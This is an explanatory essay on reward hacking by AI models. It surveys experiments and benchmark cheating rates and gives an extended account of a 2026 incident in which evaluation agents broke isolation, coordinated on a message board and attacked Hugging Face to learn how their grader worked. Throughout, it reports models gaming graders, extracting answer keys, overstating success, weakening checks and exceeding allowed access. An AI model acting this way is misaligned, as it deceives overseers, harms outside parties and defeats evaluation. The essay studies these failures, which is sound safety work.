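All these rates depend heavily on the researchers' choices. Jose and Stastny's tests were wrong, so an honest program could not pass them. Anthropic selected its 80 environments because they were hackable. Jiang and colleagues told their model to make the tests pass "by any means necessary". These choices make cheating frequent enough to study, and researchers can then compare models within the same set-up to learn what causes or reduces it. But a cheating rate of 80% or 99% in such an experiment is not an estimate of how often models cheat in ordinary use.

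In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the prompt strongly affected how often the model cheated. Their first prompt for the read-only tests said only that the model could not change them, and they saw no cheating in 160 attempts. In a larger sample, a similar prompt led to cheating in about 1% of attempts. When the prompt described the trick and allowed it, the same model cheated about 20 times as often on the same kind of problem.

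## Reward hacking observed in current AI systems

Companies also train commercial models on flawed rewards by accident. In early 2026, several versions of ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins in their answers. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) summarises the explanation OpenAI published that April. OpenAI had wanted to give its models more personality, so it created a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" persona. That reward model gave higher scores to replies that mentioned mischievous creatures than to similar replies that didn't, so training made such mentions more common. OpenAI then fine-tuned newer models on the resulting replies, and those models picked up the habit too.

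Even a tiny preference in a reward model can have this effect. Suppose eight replies to a question are equally good, but the four that mention a goblin each score 0.01 more than the rest. With GRPO's original scaling, the goblin replies get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, as if the difference had been 10 points.

The goblins were harmless and easy to spot. A similar preference for confident or flattering replies could last much longer before anyone noticed.

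### Models that cheat despite instructions

Other cases look deliberate. In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported an experiment in which it varied the instructions for one task and counted how often the model exploited the scoring. Rogero reproduces the results.

| Instruction | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
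| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help research on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

None of the instructions came close to stopping the behaviour. The differences in their results may mean little, because every figure is a multiple of 5%, which is what 20 runs per instruction would produce. In that case, the rise from 80% to 95% would be a difference of only three runs.

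In its *Frontier Risk Report* for February and March 2026, METR reported a similar rate for a newer model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. It used various elaborate methods to extract the grading criteria from the testing software. Anthropic found the same model cheating on BrowseComp, a test of web research. In some runs, it worked out which benchmark it was taking and looked for the answer key online. Anthropic documented 18 such attempts, two of which succeeded.

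Models that reward hack usually seem to know that something is wrong. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models programming tasks with tests that contradicted the written specification. In the episodes where a model cheated, it noted the conflict in its reasoning 97% of the time and considered whether anyone would catch it 35% of the time. It clearly explained the conflict to the user only 27% of the time. These figures are based on what the models wrote, so they could miss cases where a model noticed the conflict without mentioning it.

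### Rates from benchmarks

Most measurements of reward hacking come from programming tasks. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) extends them to other kinds of work with eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users don't want. In one, the model has to complete tasks stored in separate files, but one file is empty. The grading program checks only that every task has an answer in the right format, so the model can pass by inventing an answer instead of reporting the problem. In another, it is the last day of the quarter, and the model can reach its sales target only by recording an invalid sale.

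Every leading model tested exploited the scoring in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least. Letting a model give up on a task, or telling it not to exploit a particular feature, substantially reduced the exploitation but did not eliminate it.

The calculation slightly inflates the rates in two of the settings. For example, a model might withhold a rating link from angry customers to get better ratings. To measure this, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues subtracted the share of friendly customers who got no link from the share of angry customers who got none, and counted any negative result as 0. A model that treats all customers alike can therefore score above 0 by chance, but never below 0.

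Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI models for safety and security risks, published results for newer models in its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026, according to Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë*. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had released a separate test, *CheatBench* (2026), in September. The table combines Gray Swan's rates, from UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, with CheatBench rates from IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*.

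| Model | Gray Swan | CheatBench |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | – |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 | – | 39% |
| Grok | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | 78% (version not given) |
| Google's Gemini | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 75% (version not given) |

Gray Swan used 25 scenarios. With one run of each, a single cheat would give a rate of 4%, so a rate of 0.8% implies repeated runs. One cheat in 125 runs, for example, would give 0.8%. Repeating a scenario makes the result for that scenario more precise, but doesn't show how the model would behave in a new one.

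Opus 5.5 cheated much less than Grok or Gemini in both tests, but the results for OpenAI seem to conflict. Gray Swan placed four OpenAI models ahead of Opus 5.5. On CheatBench, IT Brew ranks Opus 5.5 first and Muse Spark second, so any OpenAI model included must have had a cheating rate of at least 39%. Gray Swan tested a newer OpenAI model, which may explain part of the difference.

### Why the rates are not comparable

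The reported rate of reward hacking depends first on what researchers count. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, counts an attempt to cheat even if the software blocks it or the agent later reverses it, but leaves out ambiguous cases and false claims of success. The research organisation Transluce, by contrast, searched real coding sessions with users for models that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Rogero reports that both were common, and that nearly 2% of the sessions contained severe cases.

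The same runs can give different cheating rates, depending on how cheating is defined. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), a language model gives each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.3 counts as an attempt, and a score of at least 0.85 counts as an exploit. An exploit that also earns the reward counts as successful. Suppose 40 of 100 runs score at least 0.3, 10 of these score at least 0.85, and 4 of those 10 earn the reward. The rate is then 40% for attempts, 10% for exploits and 4% for successful exploits.

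Reported rates also depend on whether they are a share of all attempts or only of successful ones. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. The model judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, Claude had retrieved a known answer instead of working one out. If half of the attempts succeeded, that would be about 32% of all attempts. Some of these cases might not count as cheating under other rules. *OWE-Bench*, for example, lets agents reuse public code.

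*CheatBench* reports that the rates of reward hacking it measures change with the wording of the task, the tools the model may use, how the grader behaves and the software that connects the model to its tools.

A model may also have a low rate because it recognised the test. Financiarul, a Romanian news site, cites an Apollo Research evaluation in which GPT-6 Astra's reasoning identified the situation as a test in about 41% to 51% of cases. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use. But it might also have behaved well without recognising the test.

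For these reasons, the fall from METR's 80% in 2025 to Gray Swan's 0.8% doesn't measure progress. Comparing old and new models on the same test is a safer way to measure it, provided that each model has the same instructions, tools and amount of time.

### Whether abler models cheat more

Rogero works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, but he calls the evidence mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor found that they generally did, except among OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench, which gives models tests that no honest solution can pass, found the same pattern except among Claude models. SpecBench, a benchmark of long programming tasks from May 2026, found that more capable models cheated less.

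These results could all be correct. An agent that cheats only when it can't solve a task honestly has a cheating rate of

$$P(\text{no honest solution}) \times P(\text{finds a loophole}) \times P(\text{uses it})$$

A more capable model is less likely to fail a task but more likely to find a loophole. Suppose a weaker model finds a loophole 20% of the time and a more capable one 80% of the time, and each uses half of the loopholes it finds. Suppose also that the weaker model fails on 40% of easy tasks and 90% of hard ones, while the more capable model fails on 5% and 60%.

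| Tasks | Weaker model cheats | Abler model cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4% | 2% |
| Hard | 9% | 24% |
| Impossible | 10% | 40% |

The more capable model cheats less than the other on easy tasks but four times as much on impossible ones, although both have the same underlying tendency to use a loophole. Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (May 2026), which Rogero also cites, similarly found that models that don't cheat on standard tasks may start to cheat on harder versions.

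Training can change a model's tendency to cheat separately from its ability. In June 2026, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often on its software tasks than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. OpenAI says Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. Astra is the more capable model, so if this result holds outside OpenAI's tests, a model can become more capable without cheating more. OpenAI warns that Astra's awareness of being tested limits what can be concluded from its evaluations.

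Giving a model more time to reason had a smaller effect. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that all six models they compared cheated more overall at high reasoning effort than at low. For three of the models, the difference was small enough to be chance, and each model cheated less at high effort in at least one setting.

The evidence is clearer that more capable models can cheat in more complicated ways. METR did not consider its measurement of Sol's ability robust, because the model had cheated to get some of its results. If a grader can't recognise such cheating, the model's higher score makes it look more capable than it is.

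### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test used ExploitGym, a benchmark from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. Each task specifies a weakness in a program that the agent must exploit to obtain a secret string, called a flag.

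Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they report that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had set up a shared message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and most or all of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

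OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked. The agents had less need for an answer key because they had already found an unintended way to produce the flags. However, they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed a grader would examine the record of each run and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs at Hugging Face that would reveal more about the grader.

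The second account explains more of what the agents did, including their extensive research into altering the records of their own runs. It still has weaknesses, because the investigators had too much material to read themselves and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 transcripts. Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators found errors in its analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them.

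The agents were also wrong about the grader, which made no such check in these runs. They had some reason to expect one, since their instructions said that other approaches would fail. Doan and Anderson report in *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm* that ExploitGym's creators had also designed a way to detect cheating. The agents' behaviour therefore depended on the scoring they expected, much as the versions of o3 behaved differently after training on documents about what their grader rewarded.

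### A caught cheat and an honest failure

Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors examined how OpenAI scored the test. According to Financiarul's summary of a Fortune article, they found that an agent that couldn't solve a task got the same failing grade whether it admitted this or the grader caught it cheating. Knox thinks this is probably one reason for what happened.

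Here the penalty is zero in the inequality for when cheating is worthwhile, so an agent that couldn't solve its task lost nothing by cheating. The newsletter EHO Musings makes a similar argument. A sensible person might have reported that the task was impossible with the tools provided, but the agents expected no reward for doing so.

The attack took place during an evaluation, which weakens this argument because evaluation scores do not update the model. The scoring rule could still have mattered if the agents reasoned about it during the test or had learned from similar rules in training.

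The transcripts give some support to the first possibility. Agents that had seen a flag obtained in the wrong way believed that the grader would disqualify them. According to Wijk and colleagues, other agents recruited these agents for risky experiments and in at least one case pointed out that the recruits had no score left to lose. Knox and his co-authors describe the same incentive.

But an agent's own score doesn't easily explain some of the behaviour. Agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin runs they might otherwise have passed, because the results would help the others. Wijk and colleagues found a general inclination to help peers, and OpenAI had trained its models to work together on shared tasks. Deducting points for detected cheating might have discouraged some agents, but it wouldn't have removed their habit of helping each other. It could also have given them a stronger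 reason to hide what they did.

### Impossible tasks and missing safeguards

Many of the agents were given tasks they could not complete as instructed. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible with the specified weakness. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Impossible tasks should all be among the unsolved ones, so either the first estimate is too high or some of the accepted solutions did not use the specified weakness.

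Whichever figure is right, the cheating was strongly linked to unsolved tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, and an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents also participated more when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning.

An agent given an impossible task has a reason to look for another route, but it could also stop and report the problem. Confusion about the rules doesn't explain why so many agents kept going. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, 2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu quotes one agent's reasoning: "External infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." He blames training that optimises models for narrow measures such as the share of tasks completed, and sees no compelling evidence that better trained and monitored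 models would escape human control.

OpenAI's report puts more weight on the unusual conditions of the test. The company had switched off some of its normal protections to measure the models' full ability. In preliminary experiments after the incident, using the instructions and software from OpenAI's commercial products could reduce the models' tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of its original level. A separate model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

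These results suggest that customers were much less likely to see such behaviour. They also show that instructions can have a large effect, unlike in METR's 2025 test. However, OpenAI changed the surrounding software at the same time as the instructions. The safeguards would have prevented the attack, but they don't explain why the models attempted it without them. The most useful evidence about the cause comes from training.

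### Tracing the behaviour to training

OpenAI later found that the unreleased model had earned rewards for cheating during training. In one task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original and copied it, and the reward reinforced this behaviour. In another, an agent had to set a post on a test website to a particular time, which the website's controls did not allow. It took control of the machine, changed the time and also received a reward.

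OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the models in the incident. In one of these runs, agents also increasingly searched for ways around the limits of their environment. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply.

The rise during training fits the theory that reward strengthened the behaviour, but doesn't prove it. The models also became more capable, so they may have found more loopholes for that reason alone. To tell these explanations apart, OpenAI would have to train a comparable model on the same tasks with the loopholes closed, as Jose and Stastny did with a much smaller model.

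The programmer Willison (2026) suspected in August that the behaviour arose while OpenAI was training a new model. The later reports partly support him. Agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, but the attack on Hugging Face came from evaluation runs in July.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first further, including with RL on reasoning tasks. The second model always cheated more, by 32% to 170% relative to the first. If the first model cheated in 20% of runs, for example, the second would cheat in about 26% to 54%. The average increase was 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because much of the training had used programming problems.

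The smallest increase was in the OLMo pair, where the first model had already learned by SFT from the answers of models trained with RL. This fits the idea that RL is a cause and that distillation can pass on the tendency to cheat. But ability also changed with training, and some of the earlier models made too little progress in the more complicated settings to reach the point where they could cheat. The comparison supports a link between this kind of training and cheating, but it doesn't show that rewards for cheating were the cause, because outside researchers don't know how often the models cheated successfully during training.

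The Qwen team at Alibaba published a comparison of a model's progress on a programming benchmark with and without a program that blocked cheating. Rogero considers this some evidence that successful cheating reinforces itself. When the team blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, agents tried to get around this with other commands.

Much of the evidence comes from the companies that trained the models. They have the training records, but they also decide which cases to investigate and what to publish, and a company that looks harder for cheating will find more of it. Even in the Hugging Face investigation, the agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training, so Wijk and colleagues could check OpenAI's account of what the agents did in July but not its account of why they had learned to do it.
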